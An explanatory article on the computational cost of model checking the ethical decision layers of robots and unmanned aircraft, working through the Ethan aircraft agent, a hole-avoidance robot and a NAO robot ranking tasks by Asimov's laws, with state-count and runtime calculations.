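# The cost of exhaustively checking ethical planners whose plans vary

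## What is checked, and why varying plans multiply the work

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build ethical considerations into machines' decisions. Much of its practical work concerns robots and unmanned aircraft that act without a person approving each step. Someone has to write ethical rules into the software, and someone then has to check whether it follows them in every situation it could meet. One extra option can make this check much slower. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues checked a robot's ethical software in under a minute when the robot had two tasks to choose between, but needed about three days when it had three.

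### A planner, an ethical layer and a robot

Many designs put the ethics in a separate component. A planner proposes courses of action, an ethical layer compares them by ethical rules and either selects one or vetoes the bad ones, and the rest of the robot carries out the result. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) starts its history of such systems with the "ethical governor" that Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted every command that involved lethal force and blocked those that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet.

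Later systems rank plans as well as vetoing them. In Ethan, which its designers tried on unmanned aircraft in unusual situations, the planner gives the ethical layer several plans, each with a note of any collision it would cause or rule of the air it would break. The ethical layer ranks the plans by an ethical policy for that context and picks the best. Bremner and colleagues put their ethical layer inside a walking robot, between the software that picks tasks and the software that turns tasks into movements. A simulator predicts where each task would leave the robot and a nearby human, played by a second robot. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, the ethical layer requests more tasks from a planner and then compares the whole set.

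The separation makes the ethics easier to check, because engineers can examine the ethical layer without also examining legs, cameras and path-finding.

### States, properties and counterexamples

The ethical layer is often a BDI agent, a program that makes decisions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Here, a belief is a stored piece of information, which may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal that the program is currently pursuing. Rules determine what the agent does, given its beliefs and goals. In an example from *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), an agent that has the goal of eating, and believes that it has money and no food, goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. In each cycle, the agent takes in new information as beliefs, finds a rule whose conditions hold,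 and carries it out.

Programs like this are well suited to exhaustive checking because they work with facts that are either present or absent. A distance sensor can return endlessly many numbers, but the agent's decisions usually depend only on whether the distance has dropped below some threshold.

Model checking is an automatic search through every reachable state of a system, or of a model of it, to see whether a stated property always holds. A state is a complete snapshot of the system at one moment. For a BDI agent, it includes all current beliefs, goals and intentions, and the point the program has reached. The state space is the set of all reachable states. A property is a precise statement about how the system behaves over time. If the search finds a run that breaks the property, the checker returns that run as a counterexample, and the programmer can see which beliefs led to the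 bad choice. If the search finishes without finding such a run, the property holds for every run of the system or model that was searched.

Properties need a language of their own. "Always", with the symbol □, means that a statement holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually", with the symbol ◇, means that it holds at some moment, now or later. The belief operator B marks a statement as something that the agent believes. Fisher and colleagues use all this on a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors:

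□ (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

In words, it is always true that if the robot believes it can leave the area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. An example of "eventually", from Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell's *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2022), is that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. The checker can refute an "always" property by finding a single state that violates it, but to refute an "eventually" property it must find a run that stops, or loops for ever, without reaching the required state.

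Much of the work on ethical layers uses Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends Java PathFinder, a checker for ordinary Java programs. Most model checkers work on an abstract description of a program, which somebody has to write first. Java PathFinder runs the program itself, on a modified version of the virtual machine that executes Java code. Where more than one thing could happen next, the machine saves its position, follows one branch to the end, then goes back and follows another. AJPF adds beliefs, goals and intentions, so that a property can refer to them, and where a system contains several agents it also branches on which agent runs next. This approach, called program model checking, has the advantage that the proof applies to the code that will run. However, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes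 such techniques as typically much slower than standard model checking.

### A stand-in for the planner

The usual method leaves the planner out of the check. The planner may be a learned component whose workings nobody can state in logic, a rule of thumb that suits one laboratory, or a product whose code the checking team cannot see. Dennis and Fisher call planning and learning techniques inherently hard to verify, which is one reason Ethan has a separate agent to judge what those techniques produce.

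The team therefore replaces the planner with a verification environment, which stands in for the planner, the sensors and the world and gives the agent every allowed input. The checker then tests whether the ethical layer chooses correctly among the plans it receives, not whether the planner produces good plans.

In the code, the stand-in picks its answers at random. For the rescue robot, Fisher and colleagues wrote a random choice between detecting a survivor and detecting nothing. AJPF treats this as a nondeterministic choice, which means it follows every possible result. When there are many such choices, AJPF covers every combination. It runs the agent on one set of answers, goes back to the last choice, supplies a different answer, and repeats this until no untried answers remain.

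One benefit of a proof that covers every possible input is that it would still hold if the planner were replaced, so long as the new planner delivers the same number of tasks in the same format. Bremner and colleagues, for example, generate their extra tasks with a heuristic that they fitted to one demonstration, and they suggest replacing it with a machine-learning method.

The drawback is that "every possible input" includes many inputs that make no sense. Suppose the stand-in reports that plan A is safer than plan B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. No plan is best, so if the property requires the agent to pick a best plan eventually, the check fails and the checker returns a counterexample that no real planner could cause. An environment that allows such combinations is called unconstrained. A constrained environment leaves out the combinations that stated assumptions exclude, which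 removes false alarms and usually shortens the search. But the proof then depends on the assumptions, and Bremner and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees they hold. They suggest proving the assumptions separately where possible, or running a monitor on the working robot that reacts when an assumption fails.

### What a successful check proves

A successful check proves that the ethical layer makes the right choice given the information it has. A traditional safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead check □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. A robot can satisfy this property and still walk into a person its camera missed.

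Fisher and colleagues defend this on two grounds. The first is that nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will cause. The second is that people judge one another in much the same way. They consider someone to have behaved safely if that person took all the available information into account and competently made the safest choice, even if things went wrong. The method also distinguishes a machine that caused harm by accident from one that chose harm knowingly. This seems a fair defence, though a person hurt by the robot may see little difference between the two. Sensor engineers still have to solve the separate problem of making the robot's beliefs accurate.

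Fisher and colleagues could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, but they did prove that once it believes it has left the path, it forms the intention to return. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) simulated a robot that tries to keep people from falling into a hole. They could not prove that nobody ever falls, because in some positions the hole lies between the robot and the person, and no choice by the ethical layer would help. An extra assumption can sometimes extend a result about beliefs to the world. For example, if the rescue robot's sensors accurately detect humans and its motors work, then it either finds the survivor or the area really is empty.

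The proof takes the ethical rules as given, so a layer that faithfully followed a terrible rule would pass the same kind of check. Bremner and colleagues tested their robot against Asimov's three laws of robotics. They say they chose these science-fiction laws as a familiar illustration and give them no special status. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) treat the choice of properties as an open question, since some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They doubt that collecting values from the people concerned is enough to guarantee a correct system.

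The model that is checked can also differ from the code that runs on the robot. The walking robot's rules were in Python, which AJPF cannot run, so Bremner and colleagues wrote software that turns the rules into a Java model. They treated the surrounding Python code as part of the environment. For full assurance, they recommend a checker that works on Python directly.

### Counting the inputs

If a planner produces n plans and each plan has k independent yes/no ethical labels, then each plan has 2^k possible label patterns, and the n plans together have (2^k)^n = 2^(kn).

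Suppose an aircraft has two plans, A and B, and two labels that can apply to each, "endangers a person" and "breaks a rule of the air". Each plan has four possible patterns: neither label, only the rule label, only the person label, or both. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 inputs, few enough to write out. The ethical layer treats danger to a person as worse than any breach of the rules, and chooses plan A in a tie. Each cell of the table shows the plan it should choose.

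| | B: neither | B: breaks rule | B: endangers person | B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: neither** | A | A | A | A |
| **A: breaks rule** | B | A | A | A |
| **A: endangers person** | B | B | A | A |
| **A: both** | B | B | B | A |

Suppose the programmer made a mistake, and the layer just counts labels and takes the plan with fewer. Fifteen of the sixteen cells come out the same. The exception is the case where A endangers a person and B only breaks a rule. Each plan has one label, so they tie and the layer takes A. A checker given the property "if the agent selects a plan that it believes endangers a person, it believes the other plan does too" would return that one input as a counterexample. A tester who tried half a dozen plausible cases could easily miss it.

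A third plan also has four possible patterns, and each can occur with any of the 16 earlier inputs, making 64 inputs in total. With n plans and k labels, each further plan multiplies the count by 2^k, and each further label multiplies it by 2^n. These counts assume that the labels are independent. If endangering a person always counted as breaking a rule too, each plan would have only three possible patterns, and the totals would be 9 for two plans and 27 for three.

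Most agents decide more than once. If the inputs can change freely at each of d decisions, there are (2^(kn))^d = 2^(knd) input histories. With three decisions, the two-plan aircraft has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 histories.

| Plans (n) | Inputs with 2 labels per plan | Inputs with 4 labels per plan | Histories with 2 labels and 3 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
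| 4 | 256 | 65,536 | 16,777,216 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |

This is state explosion, the multiplication of states that comes with each independent variable or choice.

Some ethical layers receive comparisons between plans instead of labels, and for these the number of possible inputs grows even faster. Each comparison is between two plans, and n plans form n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two plans form one pair, three form three and four form six. If each comparison has three possible results (A is better, B is better, neither is), two plans give 3 possible inputs, three give 27 and four give 729. Each extra measure of comparison, such as distance from danger or distance walked, multiplies this total by the number of possible sets of results for that measure.

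But a checker rarely has to follow every history to the end, because it stores the states it has already examined. When a run reaches a stored state, the checker turns back, because everything that could follow is already covered. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), a paper on agents that take account of the organisations they work in, describes this state matching as Java PathFinder's way of reducing the number of states it explores.

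How much work the checker saves by merging identical states depends on what the agent remembers. The following totals for the two-plan aircraft count only two kinds of state: waiting for plans, and having just received one of the 16 inputs. An agent that wipes its beliefs after every decision returns to the same waiting state, so the checker meets 1 + 16 = 17 states, however many decisions follow. If the agent also counts its decisions and stops after three, the total is 3 × 17 plus a final state, or 52. If it instead keeps every past input among its beliefs, no two histories merge, and the total is 1 + 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,369. A real program passes through several internal states for each one counted here, so its totals are larger, but they grow in the same way. Two snapshots match only if everything in them matches, so a running log in the belief store is enough to prevent merging.

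State matching can therefore limit the work added by repeated decisions. It does much less to reduce the work added by having many plans, because the checker still has to try all 2^(kn) inputs at least once from a waiting state.

### Varying plans, random events and moral uncertainty

When a verification environment varies the planner's output, it attaches no probabilities to the plans. The check covers bizarre sets of plans as thoroughly as common ones, and a single failure on any set refutes the property.

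In the simulation by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. AJPF follows both branches and ignores the probability, because it checks only whether any run breaks the property. To find the probability of a fall, the researchers exported their model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the chance of an event across all runs. A one-in-a-million chance of a fall would still refute "nobody ever falls", but a regulator might accept that risk.

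Uncertainty about ethics would remain even if the planner and the world were perfectly predictable. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) quotes MacAskill and colleagues, who define moral uncertainty as uncertainty "about moral or evaluative matters", as opposed to descriptive ones. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses the example of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. A person can know exactly what the theft would lead to and still not know whether it is right. The paper's planning model represents uncertain outcomes with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices whose results are partly random. It represents the moral theories separately, in an order of priority that allows ties.

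Moral uncertainty also affects the number of runs to check, but differently from varying plans. An ethical layer with one fixed policy does not increase the number of inputs. If a team wanted its proof to cover m policies, it could let the environment pick one at the start of each run, which would multiply the number of runs by at most m. Two labels can be ranked in two orders of priority and three labels in six, so this multiplier is modest next to the exponential growth caused by varying plans. Ethan and the walking robot both have their policies written in before the check begins, so a team that changes its mind about the ethics has to run a new check, but the new check need not be bigger than the old one.

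## Two early checks, an aircraft agent and a four-action robot

The two-plan aircraft in the worked example is a simplified version of Ethan, whose designers presented a first version in 2013. Soon afterwards, some of the same researchers checked the ethical layer of a small robot that tries to keep people out of a hole. Each property took under half a minute to check on Ethan, but one property took almost two hours on the robot's ethical layer. This is probably mainly because the aircraft team fixed the ethical labels on the plans and varied only whether each plan worked, whereas the robot team let every label on every action vary freely.

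### How Ethan ranks plans

Ethan is a programming language for BDI agents, and the aircraft agents written in it are also called Ethan. In normal flight, such an agent uses plans its programmers supplied. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assume that someone has already checked these plans against the Rules of the Air, the regulations pilots must follow. The agent uses an outside planner only when none of its own plans applies, or when it has tried one and the danger remains.

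The agent sends the planner its current goal and a list of the ethical concerns that matter at that moment. The planner sends back new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate. The agent does the ranking itself, because the designers preferred to keep the aircraft's ethical policy private. They had considered sending the ranking to the planner and asking for the single best plan. Keeping the ranking in the agent also helps with checking, because AJPF can run the program that compares the plans.

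The policy starts from four general concerns. The worst is harming people, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. These are too abstract to attach directly to a plan. For example, moving ten metres to the left might injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Each phase of flight therefore has its own list of concrete concerns, ranked by number, with higher numbers for worse violations.

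The team developed three emergency scenarios with help from a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, runway lights line both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes.

| Plan | What it puts at risk (rank) |
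|---|---|
| Turn left | the aircraft itself (1), airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | the aircraft itself (1), people (3) |
| Continue straight on | a manned aircraft (4) |

Ethan first compares plans by their most serious violation. This has rank 4 for going straight on, 3 for turning right and 2 for turning left, so the aircraft turns left and probably breaks some lights. A layer that only counted labels, like the faulty one in the earlier example, would drive into the manned aircraft, because that plan has only one label.

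When two plans tie on their most serious violation, Ethan moves down the ranks until it finds a difference. Let c(p, r) be the number of concerns of rank r that plan p violates. Plan p is more ethical than plan q if c(p, r) is smaller than c(q, r) at the highest rank where the two numbers differ. If they never differ, the plans are equally ethical. In another emergency, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land on an empty public road or in a field with overhead power lines. Both plans risk damaging critical infrastructure, a rank 4 concern. Landing in the field also risks hitting objects on the ground, a rank 3 concern, so the aircraft lands on the road.

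The program listing for the brake failure has its ranks in reverse order, with damage to the aircraft at 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 1. This is probably a slip in the paper, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But an agent that used those ranks would go straight on, and a check that defined "worse" by the same listing would pass it. Somebody would have to write the intended order into the properties separately to catch the mistake.

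### What the check of Ethan covered

The team ran its check on the third emergency, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head on. The Rules of the Air tell the agent to turn right. It does so, and the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then supplies three plans:

- turning left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2)
- returning to base, which risks hitting another aircraft (rank 4)
- making an emergency landing, which breaks a rule about flying height (rank 2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and another aircraft (rank 4)

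Ethan tries them in that order, and never tries the same plan twice for the same goal.

The planner in this check was a short piece of code that always returned these three plans with these labels. AJPF varied whether each plan succeeded, and the intruder could appear or disappear at any point. The search for each property covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an iMac with a 3.06 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory.

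There were four properties, one for each concern. The one about hitting another aircraft, which the paper calls φ4, was:

□ (B concern(φ4) → B others_violate([φ4]))

If the agent picks a plan that risks hitting another aircraft, every plan it has not yet tried must also risk a collision. For less serious concerns, there are more acceptable reasons for not choosing an untried plan. For example, if the agent picks a plan that breaks the turn-right rule, each untried plan must violate at least one of the four concerns.

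Dennis and Fisher later summed up the result by saying that the agent picks a violating plan only when all the other options are worse. The four properties prove slightly less than this. Suppose a faulty agent tried the emergency landing before the return to base. Both plans risk hitting another aircraft, but the landing also violates two other concerns, so the agent has made the wrong choice. All four properties still hold, because the return to base violates φ4, and φ4 is on every list of excuses. The properties guarantee that no untried plan has a milder worst violation than the chosen one, but not that the agent breaks ties correctly. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties could establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

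AJPF's property language had no way to mention ethics, so the team made the agent store extra beliefs about which plans were available, which it had tried and which concerns the plans violated. The team calls this undesirable because beliefs added only for checking could change how the program runs. It also calls the work preliminary and leaves open how it would scale.

### Three ways to vary the aircraft's plans

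Later checks of the aircraft agent varied more than success and failure. Dennis's slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* list the three ways the team varied the planner's output, and Dennis's *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023) repeats the list. Neither set of slides gives state counts or run times, so the last column below is calculated, except for the 54 states.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Size of a small example |
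|---|---|---|
| Whether each plan works | The plans and their labels | 54 states for three plans |
| Which plans are available | The labels on each plan | 15 non-empty sets of plans for four plans |
| Which concerns each plan violates | Only the number of plans | 4,096 inputs for three plans and four concerns |

Varying the labels gives by far the most inputs, because it tests the ranking code on every possible set of labels. It treats the plans as anonymous, so "plan 1" could be a gentle landing or a crash into a crowd. The other two methods test the agent only on plans that somebody thought of.

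*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents the fuller version of Ethan and shows that the agent carries out the most ethical available plan to the best of its beliefs. Dennis and Fisher describe one of the checks from that work, an emergency landing with four possible plans. The aircraft can land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with power lines, or in a field with people in it. AJPF tried every combination of available plans and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

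Dennis and Fisher use the landing check to find out whether the ethical rules are the right ones, whereas a proof that varies the labels on anonymous plans takes those rules as given. A pilot can read "lands on a road only if there is no empty field" and say whether the aircraft should do that.

The landing example also has coarser labels than the low-fuel emergency from 2013. In the 2013 version, the field with power lines had four labels and the road had two, and the road ranked as the better option. In the landing example, each has one label, for damage to property, so the policy treats them as equally bad. Using fewer labels makes an exhaustive check much smaller, but the agent can no longer tell some plans apart.

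Both versions depend on an assumption about context. In the 2013 design, the aircraft is always in exactly one phase of flight, and its designers know all the phases in advance. If two phases could overlap, the agent would have to combine two policies. One might rank concern A against concern B, and the other A against C, and then the agent would have no way to tell whether B is worse than C. Checking each phase separately would not reveal this problem, because each policy is complete by itself.

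### Small robots and a hole

The second system began as a set of physical experiments. In 2014 Winfield, Blum and Liu put a "consequence engine" into an e-puck, a small and fairly simple wheeled robot. Before each move, the engine simulates every action open to the robot and predicts the effects on the robot and anyone nearby. An ethical layer then uses those predictions to choose an action.

The robot had to reach a target while avoiding a hole. Other e-pucks stood in for humans and drove towards the hole. They automatically steered away from obstacles, so the robot could save one by moving into its path. Dennis and colleagues, who re-used the design in 2015, report that the robot never fell into the hole itself. With one "human", it succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The outcome depended largely on which "human" started first and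 whether the robot had time to reach both.

These trials tested a whole working robot, including its motors and timing, but they could not show that the ethical layer always picks the best action. If the robot fails to save anyone, it may have chosen badly, or chosen well but arrived too late.

### Filtering the actions

To check the choices themselves, the 2015 team rewrote the engine in a form that AJPF could run. The original was a Python program that scored each action with a weighted sum of the distance to the goal, the danger to the robot, the danger to the humans and the distance to the humans. The new version is in Java and filters the actions instead. The proofs therefore apply to the new version and not to the program that drove the e-pucks.

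The programmer must give the filter an order of priority among the types of actor, here humans first and then robots, and a number for the severity of each outcome.

1. For each action, add up the severities of everything that would happen to humans.
2. Keep the actions with the lowest total and discard the rest.
3. Among those that remain, add up the severities of everything that would happen to the robot, and again keep only the lowest.

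If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. Suppose a collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10, as in the 2014 design, and the robot can take one of three actions.

| Action | Total for the human | Total for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 10 (falls) | 0 |
| Block the human's path | 4 (collision) | 4 (collision) |
| Block the path but roll into the hole | 4 (collision) | 14 (collision and fall) |

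The first round discards standing still, although it is the best action for the robot. The second round discards the last alternative, so the robot blocks the human's path. Under this procedure, no benefit to the robot can compensate for extra harm to a human. A weighted sum can give the same result, but only if the programmer chooses the weights carefully.

The rule's designers admit that it is sometimes too strict. The robot could not choose to pass slightly too close to a person, even to avoid its own destruction, because any harm to a human outranks every harm to a robot. The engine also has no equivalent of Ethan's phases of flight, so it rates a given outcome as equally bad in all circumstances.

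### Five squares by five

AJPF needs a finite number of states, so the team replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the central square. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side, with the hole between the robot and its goal. At each step, the robot can move to any square that it can reach safely in a straight line, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

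The team used AJPF to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, so they also checked a weaker property for each human: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

Both properties held. This is surprising because, if both humans set off at the same moment, one would expect the robot to save one and leave the other, even though it had a safe path to either. The layout of the grid prevents this. The robot cannot detect that anyone is in danger until somebody has moved, and its own first move always takes it to the same far corner, the square nearest the goal that it can reach safely. From there, whenever both humans have moved, the hole blocks the way to human 2, so the robot never has to choose between two people it could save. Dennis and colleagues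 point out that a robot that picked at random among equally good squares would have produced different results.

The move to the corner also shows a limit of the engine. It simulates one action at a time, so it cannot predict that a harmless move now may leave the robot with only bad options later. When the robot moves to the corner, nobody is in danger and the engine predicts no bad outcome. Human 2 can therefore fall even if each choice is correct.

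To find out how often this happens, the team exported its model to PRISM. The exported model had only 58 states and 72 transitions, and each query took PRISM a few milliseconds. The Verifiable Autonomy project (2014), which paid for the work, published its daily notes and program changes in an open notebook, including the PRISM output for two versions of the engine.

In the earlier version, whose model had 62 states, the robot judged each action by the worst outcome for any human. If one of two humans was going to fall whatever the robot did, it had no reason to save the other, because doing so would not improve the score. The programmers changed the rule to add the harms together, so that two falls counted as worse than one. Before the change, human 1 fell with a probability of 0.125 and both humans fell with a probability of 0.0625. Afterwards, both probabilities were zero.

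### A probability with the wrong label

In the published paper, Dennis and colleagues write that human 2 falls into the hole with a probability of 0.71875, but in the notebook, PRISM computes that number as the probability that human 2 *never* falls in. If the notebook is right, the probability of a fall is 1 − 0.71875 = 0.28125, or about 28%.

The notebook is probably right. It contains the program's raw output, and its other result for the same model, that human 1 never falls, matches the paper. The project's notes from an earlier day offer some further support, because they connect the trouble with human 2 to cases where that human moves on the first step, which happens half the time. If human 2 can fall only in those cases, the chance of a fall cannot be more than 50%, so 0.71875 is impossible.

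The correction matters for any comparison with the physical robots. On the grid, human 1 never falls, so at least one human is always safe. The chance that both are safe is therefore the chance that human 2 is safe.

| | At least one human safe | Both humans safe |
|---|---|---|
| Physical trials, 2014 | about 58% | 9% |
| Grid, with the paper's figure | 100% | about 28% |
| Grid, with the notebook's figure | 100% | about 72% |

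On either reading, the results are much better on the grid than in the laboratory. Dennis and colleagues attribute this mainly to the coarseness of the grid. The robot can cross the whole area in one step, so time hardly matters, whereas in the laboratory it often ran out of time. The humans also behaved differently. In the laboratory, the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole, so each needed rescuing in every run, and small differences in starting time and direction decided the outcome. On the grid, a human may stay put for several steps. The program stops once the robot has reached its goal, so a human who has not moved by then presumably counts as safe without any help.

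PRISM's arithmetic is exact, but robots in the 58-state model jump across the room, so the results are very weak evidence of how many people a real robot would save.

### The engine on its own

The team also checked the engine without a grid, using a verification environment with four actions defined only by their names, a1 to a4. When the engine queried an action's outcomes, the environment returned any subset of four: the human falls, the robot falls, the human has a collision, the robot has a collision. Each action then has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets of outcomes, and AJPF tried all 16^4 = 65,536 combinations for the four actions.

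The team proved that if the engine selects a1 and predicts that a1 will send the human into the hole, then it predicts the same for a2, a3 and a4. They also proved that if it selects a1 and predicts that a1 will send the robot there, then it predicts that each other action will put the human in the hole, put the robot in the hole, or involve the human in a collision. These three outcomes follow from the filter, because another action can lose to a1 only by being worse for the human in the first round or at least as bad for the robot in the second.

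These proofs do not depend on the size of the grid or the robot's first move, but they cannot reveal the problem with the far corner, which arises only over a sequence of moves.

According to the Verifiable Autonomy project, one property took almost two hours to check. That averages about a tenth of a second for each of the 65,536 inputs, so most inputs were quick to check. The notebook does not name the machine that ran the check.

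The team had four properties to check, one for each outcome, all about action a1. According to the notes, equivalent properties might be needed for the other three actions. That would make 16 properties, or about 32 hours of computing if each took as long as the first and the team ran them one after another. A proof about a1 would cover the other actions if the engine treats all actions alike. It probably does, because the program is so short, but this is an assumption about the code, and a bug that affected only the last action in a list would make it false.

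Adding an action increases the number of inputs more than adding a property does, because each further action multiplies it by 16. Except for the four-action time, the times below are calculated by assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

| Actions | Inputs | Time for one property |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | about 7.5 minutes |
| 4 | 65,536 | almost 2 hours (recorded) |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | about 32 hours |
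| 6 | 16,777,216 | about three weeks |

The estimates for five and six actions are probably too low, because the engine also has more actions to compare on each input and because the checker may run short of memory. A robot could reasonably have six or more options, since on the grid it could choose among as many as 24 other squares.

Some of the 65,536 inputs could never occur on the grid. When the robot runs into a human on the grid, both have a collision, but the isolated check also includes cases where only one of them does. If the environment always returned the two collisions together, each action would have eight possible sets of outcomes instead of 16, and four actions would give 8^4 = 4,096 inputs. On the same assumption about time, the check would take about seven and a half minutes, the same as with three actions and all 16 sets of outcomes. But the proof would not cover a human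 who collides with something other than the robot.

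## A robot choosing among three tasks

Three of the researchers who checked the hole robot later worked with Bremner on the walking robot, a small humanoid called NAO, whose check took three days. Bremner and colleagues wrote its ethical rules as a BDI agent from the start, so their software could translate the rules for AJPF automatically. *Verifiable autonomy* (Bremner, 2019) dates the robot's trials to December 2017.

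The NAO's ethical layer receives comparisons between pairs of tasks, while the four-action engine received yes/no outcomes for each action. An extra task therefore adds far more inputs than an extra action did.

### Ranking tasks by Asimov's laws

Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to let a human come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

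Bremner and colleagues turned these laws into measurements. The layer compares the simulator's predictions for two tasks on the following points, in this order, until it finds a difference:

1. how far the human ends up from danger
2. how far the robot ends up from the place where a human has told it to go
3. how far the robot ends up from danger
4. a tie-breaker, which depends on how close the human already is to danger

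The robot breaks ties between tasks with a rule that does not come from Asimov. If the human is close to danger, the robot chooses the task with the shorter walk, because it might fall over on the way. If the human is far from danger, it chooses the task that gives it the longer wait at the meeting point, because arriving early leaves room for errors in its predictions.

For the three distances, the layer ignores any difference between tasks that are both good enough. In most of the trials, a human counted as safe at 1.5 metres or more from the dangerous object. A task that leaves the human 2 metres away therefore ties with one that leaves the human 3 metres away. Both beat a task that leaves the human 1 metre away, which beats one that leaves the human 0.8 metres away. Without such thresholds, a small fluctuation in the camera data could make the robot switch tasks.

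The robot chooses the task that beats both of the others. If no task does, it chooses nothing, which later caused a problem in the check.

### What the team set out to prove

The team wrote one property for each law. Each property compares the chosen task, here task 1, with an alternative, task 2.

| Law | What must hold whenever the robot chooses task 1 |
|---|---|
| First | Task 1 puts the human in no significant danger, or task 2 would put the human in greater danger. |
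| Second | If task 1 leaves the robot further from its ordered destination than task 2 would, then task 2 would put the human in more danger. |
| Third | If task 1 puts the robot in more danger than task 2 would, then task 2 would leave the robot further from its destination or put the human in more danger. |

Together, these properties cover all three distances. If the tasks differ in danger to the human, the chosen task must be the safer one. If they tie on that, the second-law property rules out a choice that is worse for the ordered destination. If they tie on both, the third-law property rules out a choice that is worse for the robot. An agent could break ties wrongly and still satisfy Ethan's four properties. The NAO's properties prevent this for the laws but not for the final tie-breaker, so a robot that always took the longer walk could still satisfy them.

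A robot that never chose a task would also pass, because the first three properties apply only after a choice. The team therefore added a fourth property, which requires the robot to eventually select one of its tasks.

The formulas printed for the first and third laws do not match their descriptions. Read literally, the first-law formula would forbid the robot from choosing the safer task. These mismatches look like slips in the paper, with symbols swapped or reversed. The verification files that Bremner and colleagues archived online should show which versions AJPF checked.

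### Three days for each property

The team ran AJPF on an iMac with a four-core 3.4 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory.

| | Two tasks | Three tasks, constrained environment |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |
| First-law property | 43 s | 64 h 10 min 23 s |
| Second-law property | 48 s | 72 h 33 min 22 s |
| Third-law property | 52 s | 76 h 19 min 7 s |

With three tasks and an unconstrained environment, the model became too large, and the team stopped the check after a week.

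AJPF explores the whole state space again for every property, so checking the three laws took 213 hours of computing in total, or almost nine days. Proving that the robot eventually selects a task took about three more days. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), a paper on a different agent language, describes this repeated exploration as a drawback of AJPF.

These properties compare task 1 only with task 2. Bremner and colleagues note that similar properties would cover the other pairs. Any of the three tasks could be chosen, with either of the others as the alternative, so there are six cases and 18 properties. At the recorded speeds, checking all 18 would take about 53 days. A team could probably avoid most of that time by joining the properties into one long formula and searching once. But longer formulas take longer to check, since the third-law property took about a fifth longer than the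 first-law one on the same states.

Bremner and colleagues concede that the check may seem slow, but point out that it is automatic. A programmer supplies the rules and a list of inputs, and nobody has to translate the program by hand or guide the proof. This is a good defence when the set of rules is finished, but a weaker one when a programmer changes one line and then waits more than a week to find out whether the robot still obeys all three laws.

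### Where the inputs come from

Each pair of tasks needs five comparisons. The three distances have three possible results each: one task is better, the other is better, or they tie. Walking distance and waiting time have only two results each, because the team assumed that no two tasks tie on these. One pair therefore has

3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108

possible sets of results.

Two tasks form one pair, which has 108 combinations. The environment also chooses whether the human is close to danger, which doubles the number of inputs to 216. Three tasks form three pairs, with 108 × 108 × 108 = 1,259,712 combinations, and the danger flag doubles this to 2,519,424, so adding the third task multiplies the inputs by 11,664. Adding an action to the four-action engine multiplied its inputs by only 16, because the action brought one new set of labels and no new pairs. Four tasks form six pairs, which gives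 the NAO about 1.6 trillion combinations before the danger flag doubles them.

These figures assume that the environment supplies all five comparisons every time, although the robot uses only one of the two tie-breaking measures in any decision.

These figures also count inputs, not states. The model passes through several states on each input, and different runs can share states. The two-task check had 1,192 states for 216 inputs, about 5.5 per input, but the ratio may differ with three tasks.

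### A false alarm

With two tasks, one always beats the other. Even if all three distances tie, walking distance or waiting time separates the tasks. When there are three tasks, however, the unconstrained environment can return comparisons that form a cycle, so every task loses to another and the robot selects none. AJPF quickly returned such a case as a counterexample to the property that the robot eventually selects a task.

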